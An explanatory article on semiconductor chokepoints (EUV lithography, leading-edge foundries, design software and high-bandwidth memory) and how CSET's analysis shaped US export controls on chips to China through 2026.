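# Semiconductor chokepoints as a basis for AI policy

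## What a chokepoint is and how an AI chip is made

A semiconductor chokepoint is an input that advanced computer chips require and that only one state, or a small group of allied states, can supply. Chokepoints matter for AI policy because training and running AI systems takes very large amounts of computing power ("compute"), which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centers. A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make those chips, or the machines, software and materials used to produce them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mapped this concentration in detail, and the historian Chris Miller described it in the book *Chip War*. It is the basis for two kinds of policy. The United States and its allies restrict exports to China to hold back Chinese chipmaking and AI. Separately, some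 researchers have proposed overseeing AI development by tracking and controlling access to compute, an approach called compute governance.

### From design to finished chip

Most AI processors are either graphics processing units (GPUs), which turned out to suit AI training, or chips designed only for AI. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD, both American, specify what the chip should do, design a circuit, turn it into a physical layout, and check that the chip would work. People drew layouts by hand until the 1970s, but modern chips have billions of transistors, so designers now depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software, nearly all of it from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called "core IP", from firms such as Arm in Britain.

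Fabrication turns the layout into a physical chip, in a factory called a fab. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a study for CSET, describes the process. A furnace forms a cylinder of silicon, which a wafer maker cuts into discs called wafers. Japanese firms have over half the wafer market. The fab then builds the chip up in layers, sometimes dozens. For each layer, one machine deposits a film of material on the wafer and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate carrying the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves the resist along that pattern. Etching tools carve the pattern into the film underneath. The fab strips off the remaining resist, polishes the layer flat and begins the next one, with inspection at every stage. American,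 Japanese and Dutch firms dominate the supply of these machines, which are known as semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). The Dutch firm ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used for the leading generation of chips.

Some companies, including Intel, both design chips and run the fabs that make them. Nvidia and AMD own no fabs and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures chips other firms have designed. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a node and is labelled in nanometers, with smaller labels for denser chips. For the newest nodes, the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan, with Samsung of South Korea as the main alternative.

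Packaging is the last stage. A packaging firm cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts each one on a base that connects it to other components, encloses it and tests it. For AI chips, this stage also joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside it and feed it data. Packaging used to be cheap, labour-intensive work that companies moved to developing countries, and Chinese firms are good at it, but advanced packaging is more difficult. Khan and colleagues noted in 2021 that the connections between logic and memory were growing denser much more slowly than the chips themselves, so packaging had begun to limit performance. The whole process of making a chip often involves more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings.

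### Necessity, exclusive control and time

Khan and colleagues rated China's ability in each segment of this chain. They called a segment a chokepoint if they rated that ability low, minimal or absent, reasoning that advanced chip production needs the segment's products and only the United States and its allies make them.

That definition has two conditions, and many inputs meet only one. Every silicon chip needs silicon, but China mines 64 percent of it and the allies have large reserves, so neither side can deprive the other. Core IP is less clear-cut. The 2021 study reported that 95 percent of Chinese chips contained designs licensed from Arm, but Chinese firms could in principle build on free, open architectures such as RISC-V instead. Khan and colleagues thought this might take years, and kept core IP on the list.

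The definition is also relative to a target country. These are chokepoints in China's supply chain, and China could draw up a similar list for its rivals' supply chains. In 2019, for instance, it produced about 96 percent of the world's low-grade gallium.

The two conditions don't specify how long a substitute would take. The companion policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), says that only the allies can supply these items "for now", and much depends on how long that lasts. An endnote in the longer study partly addresses this by saying that a chokepoint is more robust if the item is tangible and hard to copy, expensive, dependent on unwritten know-how, and made by few suppliers because entry costs are so high. These are all reasons to expect a long wait for a replacement. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) explicitly requires that a true chokepoint have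 no substitutes in the short term. Its counterexample is medical masks. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, and when China curbed exports the shelves emptied. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production.

If the target's existing stock lasts *s* years and a substitute takes *t* years, a cutoff reduces current output only during the *t − s* years in between, and not at all if *s* is larger. Khan points out that lithography machines already in Chinese fabs could run for years before falling into disrepair, while photoresist is used up during production. A ban on photoresist would therefore shrink production fairly soon, while a ban on machines would mostly prevent growth, since a new fab needs new machines. Substitutes can also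 take a long time to develop. Khan estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines. *t* also includes the time needed to adopt a substitute once it exists. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists switching costs and qualification periods alongside inventories and construction time. A fab has to test a new material before relying on it, and a firm that changes its AI chips may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers.

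### What a chokepoint is not

A bottleneck is a step where capacity is short for every buyer. If packaging lines were fully booked for a year, American and Chinese customers would wait in the same queue, and no government would gain leverage over another. The shortage would end once someone built more lines. A chokepoint lets a government cut off particular buyers even when there is no shortage. An EDA vendor can supply one more customer at almost no extra cost, but a Chinese designer would still go without the software if Washington banned the sale.

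Nor does a large market share settle the matter. In 2019 Chinese firms had less than 1 percent of the market for each of the two main kinds of memory chip, which is about as lopsided as EDA. But ordinary memory is closer to a commodity, producers compete mostly on price, and two Chinese firms were already building capacity. Khan and colleagues concluded that memory design was unlikely to remain a major chokepoint. (HBM, which that study did not single out, is harder to make.)

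Sometimes the country that wants to use a chokepoint depends on the same concentrated suppliers as its target. The United States had no state-of-the-art foundry in 2021, and Khan warned that if AMD and Nvidia lost access to foreign foundries in a crisis, they could not produce their most advanced chips at all. A war over Taiwan would therefore hurt both sides. This is why Fishman adds a requirement of asymmetric harm, meaning that a cutoff must hurt the target more than the country imposing it, and gives Chinese rare earths as a clear example. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024, while US Geological Survey researchers estimate that losing 30 percent of the supply of neodymium alone would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. The harm is rarely so one-sided with chips. Even ASML relies on outside suppliers of optics, lasers and electronics,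 some of them in other countries.

### Why value is a poor guide

Khan and colleagues provide data for testing whether chokepoints lie in the segments with the most revenue. They divided each segment's 2019 revenue by the size of the whole semiconductor market ($444.5 billion) to get its share of the chain's value. For each country, they then multiplied its market share in each segment by that segment's share of value and added up the results. The table gives the main figures and breaks down the American contribution by segment.

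| Segment | Share of chain's value | US market share | US contribution (points) | Taiwan's market share | China's market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 12.7 | 19% | 7% |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 14.0 | 6% | 5% |
| Fab machines | 14.9% | 44% | 6.6 | <1% | 1% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 2.7 | 29% | 14% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 0 | 16% | 4% |
| Packaging and testing machines | 2.4% | 23% | 0.6 | 3% | 9% |
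| EDA software | 1.5% | 96% | 1.4 | 0% | <1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 0.5 | 1% | 2% |
| Whole chain | 100% | 39% | 39 | 12% | 6% |

(The American points in the table sum to a little over 38, not 39, because the published market shares are rounded.)

EDA software accounts for 1.5 percent of the chain's value, and the American share of it is 96 percent, so it contributes about 1.4 of the 39 percentage points that Khan and colleagues credit to the United States. Assembly, testing and packaging contributes nearly twice as much. But a designer who loses access to American packaging firms can take the work to Taiwan or China, while one who loses American EDA software cannot finish an advanced chip. Revenue can therefore be a poor guide to leverage, which depends on what customers would lose without the input.

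Taiwan's 19 percent share of fabrication, by contrast, understates its importance. That share is smaller than those of the United States (33 percent) and South Korea (22 percent), but it covers every kind of chip, including memory, sensors and simple power components made on old nodes. TSMC alone had 54 percent of the foundry market for logic chips, which perform calculations and include AI processors, and it had a larger share at the leading edge. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel had significant capacity at 10 nanometers or below, and Intel mostly made its own designs. In practice, an American company that wanted an AI chip made on the newest node had to use TSMC or Samsung, both foreign companies.

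The shares for design, fabrication and packaging are estimates, because firms that both design and manufacture chips do not report the two activities separately. The shares are also based on where a firm has its headquarters, not where its factories are. In 2021, foreign companies owned over 40 percent of the chipmaking capacity inside China. Both locations matter for export controls, because a government may have authority over the firm, the site or neither.

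### Hubs, payments and physical goods

The theory behind the term comes largely from political science. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, try to explain how the United States could penalise foreign firms that might have no presence on American soil. They argue that businesses tend to connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, so networks come to centre on a few hubs without anyone planning it. Most of these hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network. The state also needs suitable laws and agencies. The US government, for example,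 could collect internet traffic through American companies but lacked the institutions to make those companies shut other countries out.

Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them. SWIFT kept a duplicate of its data in Virginia, which made refusal much harder, and American investigators secretly used the records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 a US Senate committee moved to allow sanctions on SWIFT itself, the European Union banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's top priorities in the nuclear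 talks. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal, and the EU opposed a second cutoff. SWIFT, under threat of American sanctions, dropped key Iranian institutions anyway, and European politicians began to discuss payment channels of their own.

Farrell and Newman's theory carries over to chips less than the shared vocabulary suggests. They studied finance and the internet and touched on supply chains only briefly. They also distinguished their theory from the older idea of bilateral dependence, in which one state relies on another for a good and has no other supplier. CSET's chokepoints look much like that older idea. Networks are still relevant because the chip supply chain runs through so many countries. A chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes for a Chinese customer may depend on American software and Dutch machines, which gives several governments a possible point of control. Those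 governments also have to agree, and the SWIFT dispute of 2018 suggests that agreement may not last.

Replacing a chip chokepoint also differs from replacing a financial one. A rival to SWIFT is of little use until many banks join it. China's own system for clearing payments in its currency had about 1,700 participants by 2026, according to Fishman, who regards it as insurance and not yet a serious challenge to the dollar. A Chinese lithography machine is useful to China if it works well enough in Chinese fabs, even if nobody abroad buys one. The obstacles are engineering, capital and suppliers, and a determined state can work on those without persuading the rest of the world to switch. It also has time to do so, because a fab cut off from ASML keeps the machines it has, while a bank cut off from SWIFT immediately loses access to its payment messaging.

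The panopticon effect is weaker still. Every SWIFT message passes through the hub, which therefore has a record of who paid whom. A chipmaker knows its direct customers, but after a chip has gone through a distributor or two, neither the maker nor any government learns in the ordinary course of trade where the chip is or what it is computing.

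## Four chokepoints: lithography, leading-edge fabrication, design software and memory

To make competitive AI chips on its own, China would have to replace foreign lithography machines, leading-edge foundries, design software and high-bandwidth memory. By late 2026 its firms had made some progress on each. News reports often make it hard to tell how much, because they treat any working machine as a replacement. A prototype shows only that a device can work. Limited production gives customers a few units, mostly for testing. A chokepoint ends with volume production, when fabs can run a machine around the clock at an affordable cost.

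### How an EUV machine works

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

half-pitch = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With *k* at 0.3, they can print lines at a half-pitch of about 43 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with an aperture of only 0.33 the result is about 12 nm. (Node names such as "7 nm" are labels and don't correspond to these distances.)

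A fab can print finer patterns with immersion DUV by splitting one layer over several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometers, so the extra steps add cost and defects.

EUV light is very hard to make. In *Chip War* (2022), Miller describes how ASML's machines do it. A generator shoots out droplets of molten tin, each about 30 millionths of a meter wide. A laser hits every droplet twice, first to warm it and then to blast it into plasma at around half a million degrees, and the plasma emits EUV light. This happens about 50,000 times a second. Glass and air both absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. The photomask is also a mirror, unlike the transparent plates in older machines. Each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten of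 them. The source therefore has to be very powerful to expose wafers quickly enough.

### Why ASML is the only seller

ASML began shipping demonstration EUV machines in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung did not use its EUV machines in commercial production until 2019. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to keep the work going. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. A rival would have to find the money, the suppliers and a leading chipmaker willing to test unfinished machines on its own wafers. ASML also has 98.7 percent of the immersion DUV market, and Nikon of Japan has the rest.

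Miller's history also describes the role of policy. American national laboratories did much of the early research, and Intel organised a consortium to commercialise it in 1997. The US government let ASML join but kept Nikon out, because officials then saw Japan as the main competitor. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last significant American lithography company.

Miller's book can fairly be criticized for its central metaphor of a war between states, which makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography look like an American possession when several countries share it. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* attributes the technology to decades of joint research by universities, companies and governments, and Miller covers much of that cooperation. The mirrors come from Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company in which ASML holds 24.9 percent and which makes EUV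 optics only for ASML. Trumpf, also German, supplies the lasers. The light sources come from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. The Dutch government licenses the finished machines, but the American or German government could also stop production by withholding parts, and none of the three countries could build an EUV machine alone.

### China's lithography machines in 2026

China has advanced most in immersion DUV. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun making these machines and planned to produce about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES,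 2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five by the end of July. This production is limited and came late. Khan and colleagues noted in 2021 that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), whose engineers have since joined Aishengna, planned a 28 nm immersion machine for 2021 or 2022.

It is also unclear how much these machines depend on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng, another firm whose engineers joined Aishengna, co-developed the immersion machine that Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry, are testing. In September the Financial Times reported that this machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses came from second-hand ASML machines, the supply of old machines would limit how many new ones China could build. Chinese suppliers also have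 less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*).

China has EUV prototypes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state project involving Huawei had built a machine that produces EUV light, partly from salvaged ASML components, but had not yet made working chips. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate light source that it said was 90 percent domestic. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), its output is just over 15 watts, while ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018. With the same optics and photoresist, an exposure that takes 10 seconds at 250 watts would take nearly three minutes at 15. ASML is now working on a 1,000-watt source, according to Shilov's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle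 accelerator chipmaking tech* (2026).

CSET forecast in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to produce commercial EUV machines. The forecast will prove wrong if China has them before 2031, but the evidence so far supports it. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that Langdao's light source is three to five years from mass production, which would put this one component in mass production between 2029 and 2031. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years.

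The AI Futures Project's June 2026 forecast is more explicit about its method. It takes the time that ASML and the wider industry needed to reach large-scale commercial use and adds it to a comparable starting point in China.

| Milestone | Basis | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV capable of 7 nm | History of the industry | 2002 + 30 years = 2032 | 2011 + 27 years = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV capable of 7 nm | Closest ASML machine | 2025 + 8 years = 2033 | 2025 + 11 years = 2036 |
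| EUV capable of 5 nm | History of the industry | 2015 + 23 years = 2038 | 2021 + 23 years = 2044 |
| EUV capable of 5 nm | Closest ASML machine | 2025 + 12 years = 2037 | 2025 + 14 years = 2039 |

The forecast predates the news about Aishengna, which changes it only slightly. The AI Futures Project had expected a Chinese production model in 2027 and compared it to a machine ASML shipped in 2009. ASML took six more years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion machines three years after that. If China reached the 2009 stage in 2026, the same gaps would put a Chinese machine capable of 7 nm in 2032 and commercial 7 nm production in 2035.

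These are extrapolations from a single company's history, and China's path could be shorter. Chinese engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to use xenon instead of tin. They have old ASML machines to take apart and former ASML employees to explain them, and AI may speed up the software and simulation work. But ASML could draw on Zeiss and Trumpf, which already led the world in their fields, and on chipmakers at the technological frontier.

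Until recently Chinese fabs also avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's were better. But since the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, at least half the equipment for new capacity has had to be domestic, so the new machines will have buyers even if they perform poorly. In 2025 the domestic share of Chinese fabs' purchases was over 40 percent for etching and deposition tools but only 18 percent for lithography, and most of those lithography machines were for old nodes or packaging.

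### Leading-edge fabrication

In Miller's account, TSMC owes its start to Taiwan's government, which recruited Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, and put up nearly half of the initial capital in 1987. Chang promised that the company would never design its own chips, so designers could hand over their plans without helping a competitor. Orders from many customers kept the fabs full. The revenue paid for the next generation of technology, and the volume gave TSMC's engineers more wafers to learn from. As each node cost more than the last, rivals dropped out. GlobalFoundries, the largest American foundry, stopped developing nodes beyond 12 nm in 2018.

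TSMC now makes chips at 2 nm. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all foundry revenue at about 70 percent in mid-2025, up from the 54 percent that Khan and colleagues reported for logic foundries. Estimates of its share at the most advanced nodes are usually around 90 percent. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC's was $8 billion in 2024.

Without EUV machines, SMIC makes 7 nm chips by multipatterning on immersion machines, most of which it bought from ASML. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC has been expanding output at 14 nm and 7 nm. SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips, but the AI Futures Project says its yield, the share of chips that work, is not yet viable. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for chips at these nodes and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. At the same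 cost per wafer, a third of the yield means three times the cost per working chip, so SMIC's prices probably didn't cover its costs.

Defects reduce yield, the share of usable chips, more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are bigger. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit area. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 82 percent of 1 cm² phone chips would be free of defects, but only 20 percent of 8 cm² AI processors. Manufacturers can still use some defective chips by switching off the damaged parts. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI processors to nearly 40 percent, from about 20 percent a year earlier.

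Khan estimated in 2021 that a country stuck at 7 nm, as China may be, would pay less than twice as much for its chips as one with access to 5 nm, then the leading node. A country held above 16 nm would pay about five times as much. Khan therefore warned that blocking EUV alone might have too little effect, and wanted controls on immersion machines too. The cost gap at 7 nm has presumably grown since TSMC moved to 2 nm, but a state that badly wants AI chips can still afford it if it has enough immersion machines to make up for the wafers it wastes.

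Several governments have some hold over TSMC. Taiwan has legal authority over the company and most of its fabs. The United States can also stop TSMC from serving a Chinese customer, because no advanced fab can run without American equipment, and TSMC complied when Washington used this leverage against Huawei in 2020. But that leverage would not keep TSMC running in a war or a blockade. The United States can therefore use TSMC as a chokepoint to deny chips to China, but American companies' reliance on it is a weakness that China could exploit even without being able to make 2 nm chips itself. New American fabs reduce this exposure somewhat. TSMC has made 4 nm chips in Arizona since late 2024, though its newest node is still in Taiwan. Intel began production in Arizona on its most advanced process in late 2025, mainly for its own products.

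### Design software

Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates a description of what a chip should do into a network of logic gates, places the gates, routes the wires between them and checks the result. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market. Siemens EDA was the American company Mentor Graphics until Siemens, of Germany, bought it in 2017. Khan's figure of 96 percent for the American market share evidently counts it as American, since the companion study puts Europe's share at zero. Most of Siemens EDA's development remains in the United States, so the US government can cut off access to EDA software almost alone, as it briefly did in 2025.

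Their ties to foundries help protect the software vendors. For each node, a foundry writes a process design kit, a set of files describing the transistors it can make and the rules a layout must follow. The software needs this kit to produce a design the foundry can build. Vendors and foundries work together for years on each new node, and a designer about to spend millions of dollars on photomasks has little reason to trust a tool that nobody has tried on that node.

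Khan saw two ways to use these kits. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could keep their foundries' kits from Chinese software companies, which then couldn't support customers who manufacture at TSMC or Samsung. Or Washington could stop American vendors from accepting kits from Chinese fabs, which would leave those fabs without American software for their own processes. Export law may not cover the second option, because nothing is exported if a Chinese fab sends its kit to an American company and gets no technology back.

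A Chinese designer that loses its licence may still be able to use the software, since Khan warned that customers can pirate any EDA tool already installed on their own computers. This makes software a weaker chokepoint than a lithography machine, which can't be copied this way. Pirated software becomes outdated because the user gets no updates or technical support. It may remain useful for years on a known process, but moving to a new one is harder without the vendor's help.

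China has also been writing its own design software. Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. Empyrean, the best-known Chinese vendor, is strongest in analog chips, which have far fewer transistors than AI processors. In 2025, the most advanced digital designs still depended mainly on American tools. But a Chinese designer whose chips are made at SMIC needs tools only for SMIC's processes, so a domestic vendor doesn't have to match everything Synopsys sells.

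### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch data. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of it to generate one token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the read takes around 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators partly get around this by serving many users with each read, but memory speed still often limits how fast the model runs, and ordinary server memory is several times slower than HBM.

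High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because its chips are stacked next to the processor, which keeps the connections to the processor short and allows many more of them. To make a stack, a manufacturer thins 8, 12 or more DRAM chips (the standard type of working memory), stacks them, and connects them with thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99 percent chance of being good, 89 percent of stacks work, but at 95 percent per layer only 54 percent do.

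Only three companies make HBM in large volumes: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They already dominated DRAM, and they develop each generation of HBM with AI chip designers, who spend months testing it. The South Korean government has authority over SK Hynix and Samsung, but both also use American equipment, which gives the US government leverage over them, as it does over TSMC.

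Khan's main list of export control targets in 2021 did not include memory. Khan and colleagues expected memory design to stop being a major chokepoint, and they were largely right about ordinary DRAM. The Chinese firm ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016, was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker by 2025. But large language models sharply increased demand for HBM, the part of the memory market where Chinese firms were weakest.

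CXMT is also trying to catch up in HBM. Trade press reported in late 2025 that it had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, and aimed for volume production in 2026. SK Hynix started producing HBM3 in 2022, so meeting that target would put CXMT about four years behind. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI processors would use HBM of its own design. Stacking relies heavily on etching, deposition and packaging, where Chinese equipment makers and packaging firms are relatively strong, so China will probably replace foreign HBM sooner than foreign EUV machines. But the DRAM chips in the stack still need good lithography. The three leading makers have begun using EUV for them, while CXMT has to use immersion machines and is among the expected buyers of those made by Aishengna.

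## The argument for export controls on chokepoints, and what happened

Two papers set out the case for using chokepoints against China's chip industry before the United States adopted much of it. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, made the case briefly for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Khan developed it for CSET in 2021. The argument has five premises:

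1. Strategically important technologies need advanced chips.
2. China cannot make advanced chips without tools from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.
3. Those countries can agree to withhold the tools.
4. China would take a long time to replace them.
5. The companies that sell the tools can bear the loss.

Khan and Flynn concluded that the allies should refuse to sell China the tools for advanced fabs, so that China would have to keep importing advanced chips. The allies would keep selling it those chips for ordinary commercial use and withhold them only from buyers such as the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. Khan and Flynn made these sales part of the strategy because they expected Chinese companies to order less from Chinese fabs if they could buy good foreign chips.

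An old chip can do any calculation a new one can, so the claim that AI or weapons design "needs" advanced chips is about cost. Khan and Flynn estimated the cost of making 90.7 billion transistors at each node and running them for three years, and found that newer nodes were far cheaper. The difference matters a great deal for AI, which uses thousands of chips, and much less for a weapon that contains a few. Khan therefore also wanted controls on electron-beam lithography, which can make advanced chips in small numbers.

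Khan and Flynn reported that manufacturing equipment accounts for up to 80 percent of the cost of building a fab. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90 percent of the equipment market and China about 2 percent. Khan and Flynn expected China to catch up slowly because the equipment is complex, the incumbents had a long head start, China lacked experienced engineers and its planners allocated money badly. Of the first $12.7 billion that a Chinese state fund spent on chips, 65 percent went to fabs and only 8 percent to equipment and materials.

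The premise about losses depends on the claim that global demand for chips is the same wherever the fabs are, so if China builds fewer fabs, other countries will build more and buy the same tools. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if the company could not sell a machine to one country, "we'll ship it to customer C and country D".

Khan and Flynn also forecast that if China eventually lost all its capacity at 45 nm and below for lack of tools, its share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. On a measure that gives more weight to advanced chips, its share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent.

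### Where to set the cutoff

A ban on tools has to set a starting node. Khan compared four options, giving costs relative to those of 5 nm chips, the most advanced in 2021.

| Ban on tools for | What defines the cutoff | Cost of the chips China could still make | Projected 2021 equipment sales at stake | China's existing capacity below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Most production uses immersion DUV | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Significant |
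| 28 nm and below | All production requires immersion DUV | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Small |
| 16 nm and below | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Minimal |
| 5 nm and below | EUV | Under 2 times | $0 | None |

Suppose a company could train an AI model for $100 million on 5 nm chips, and chips were its only cost. The same training would cost a Chinese company about $500 million with a cutoff at 16 nm, $1.3 billion at 28 nm, and $2.5 billion at 45 nm. A government might pay $500 million for one important model, but a business serving millions of users would find it harder to keep paying five times as much for every answer.

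The sales column shows what the allies would give up. Lowering China's ceiling from the 5 nm cutoff to the 16 nm one multiplies its costs by at least 2.5 and puts $1.1 billion of sales at risk. Going on to 28 nm multiplies them by another 2.6 but puts a further $6.4 billion at risk. The last step, to 45 nm, nearly doubles China's costs and adds $2.1 billion to the sales at risk. On these figures, 16 nm offers the best trade-off. The figure at 5 nm is zero because China was already unable to buy EUV machines, so a ban there would cost suppliers no additional sales and change little.

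Khan and Flynn recommended the 45 nm cutoff for lithography in 2020. A year later Khan thought 28 or 16 nm would be effective for longer, because China already had many fabs at 45 nm and below, so a ban would mostly stop it from adding more. Khan also warned that any cutoff would have little effect if officials kept approving most licence applications, as they were then doing. Khan recommended a presumption of denial for licences for Chinese fabs, with Congress checking that officials followed it.

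### From the EUV licence to the chip ban

Governments had already begun to impose such controls. In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. That May, the United States barred American companies from selling to the telecoms firm Huawei without a licence. The ban did not cut Huawei off at first, because the company began switching to suppliers elsewhere, but it hurt the leading American chip companies, which had median revenue declines of 4 to 9 percent.

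The US government closed the gap in 2020 by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Any fab that used American equipment or software now needed a licence to make chips for Huawei. TSMC complied, and Huawei lost its main source of advanced chips.

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration extended this approach from one company to a whole country. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, called the new rules a "genuine landmark". He wrote that they aimed to deny China high-end AI chips, the software to design its own, the tools to manufacture them, and the components to build those tools.

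The 2022 rules on chipmaking tools were close to Khan's proposal. For logic chips, they applied to fabs in China producing at 16 or 14 nm and below, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs and case-by-case review for foreign-owned ones. The rules on chips went much further than Khan had proposed, blocking exports of chips above a performance threshold to every buyer in China, civilian or military. Khan had wanted exports "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses" and warned that a broad ban could irreparably harm the American chip industry.

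One reason for the change was the risk that China would use American chips for surveillance and military supercomputing. According to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, American companies had designed over 90 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centers, and procurement records showed Chinese buyers openly seeking them for these purposes. A seller cannot easily verify that a chip stays with a civilian customer. The goal had also changed. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

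Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China that fell under the threshold, and in October 2023 the administration rewrote the threshold to cover them. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of tools and software. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the controls as moving up the supply chain, from chips to the tools that make them and then to the parts inside those tools.

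### How much the papers influenced policy

Neither paper could have influenced the Dutch decision of 2019, which came before both. There is a better case that they influenced the 2022 rules. Much of the part on chipmaking tools matches Khan's recommendations, and people who knew the argument well were in government. Khan served on the staff of the National Security Council and as an adviser at the Commerce Department, which writes the export rules. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, took White House technology posts in 2021.

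But job titles don't show who drafted which clause. Officials had already learned from the Huawei rule that American tools gave them authority over foreign fabs, and they could have arrived at the rest themselves. They also rejected Khan's advice on selling chips, a central part of the plan. The papers probably gave officials a worked-out proposal for tools when they wanted one. It is hard to say more without the internal drafts.

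### Should the United States sell China chips?

An early objection to the chip ban resembled Khan and Flynn's own position. *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (Center for a New American Security, 2023) accepts that the power to deny chips is valuable but argues that the United States used it too soon. If advanced AI needs more and more computing power, a later cutoff would hurt more than an early one. By this argument, cutting China off in 2022 gave up that future leverage and pushed China to make its own chips, so it would have been better to keep selling and preserve the option of stopping.

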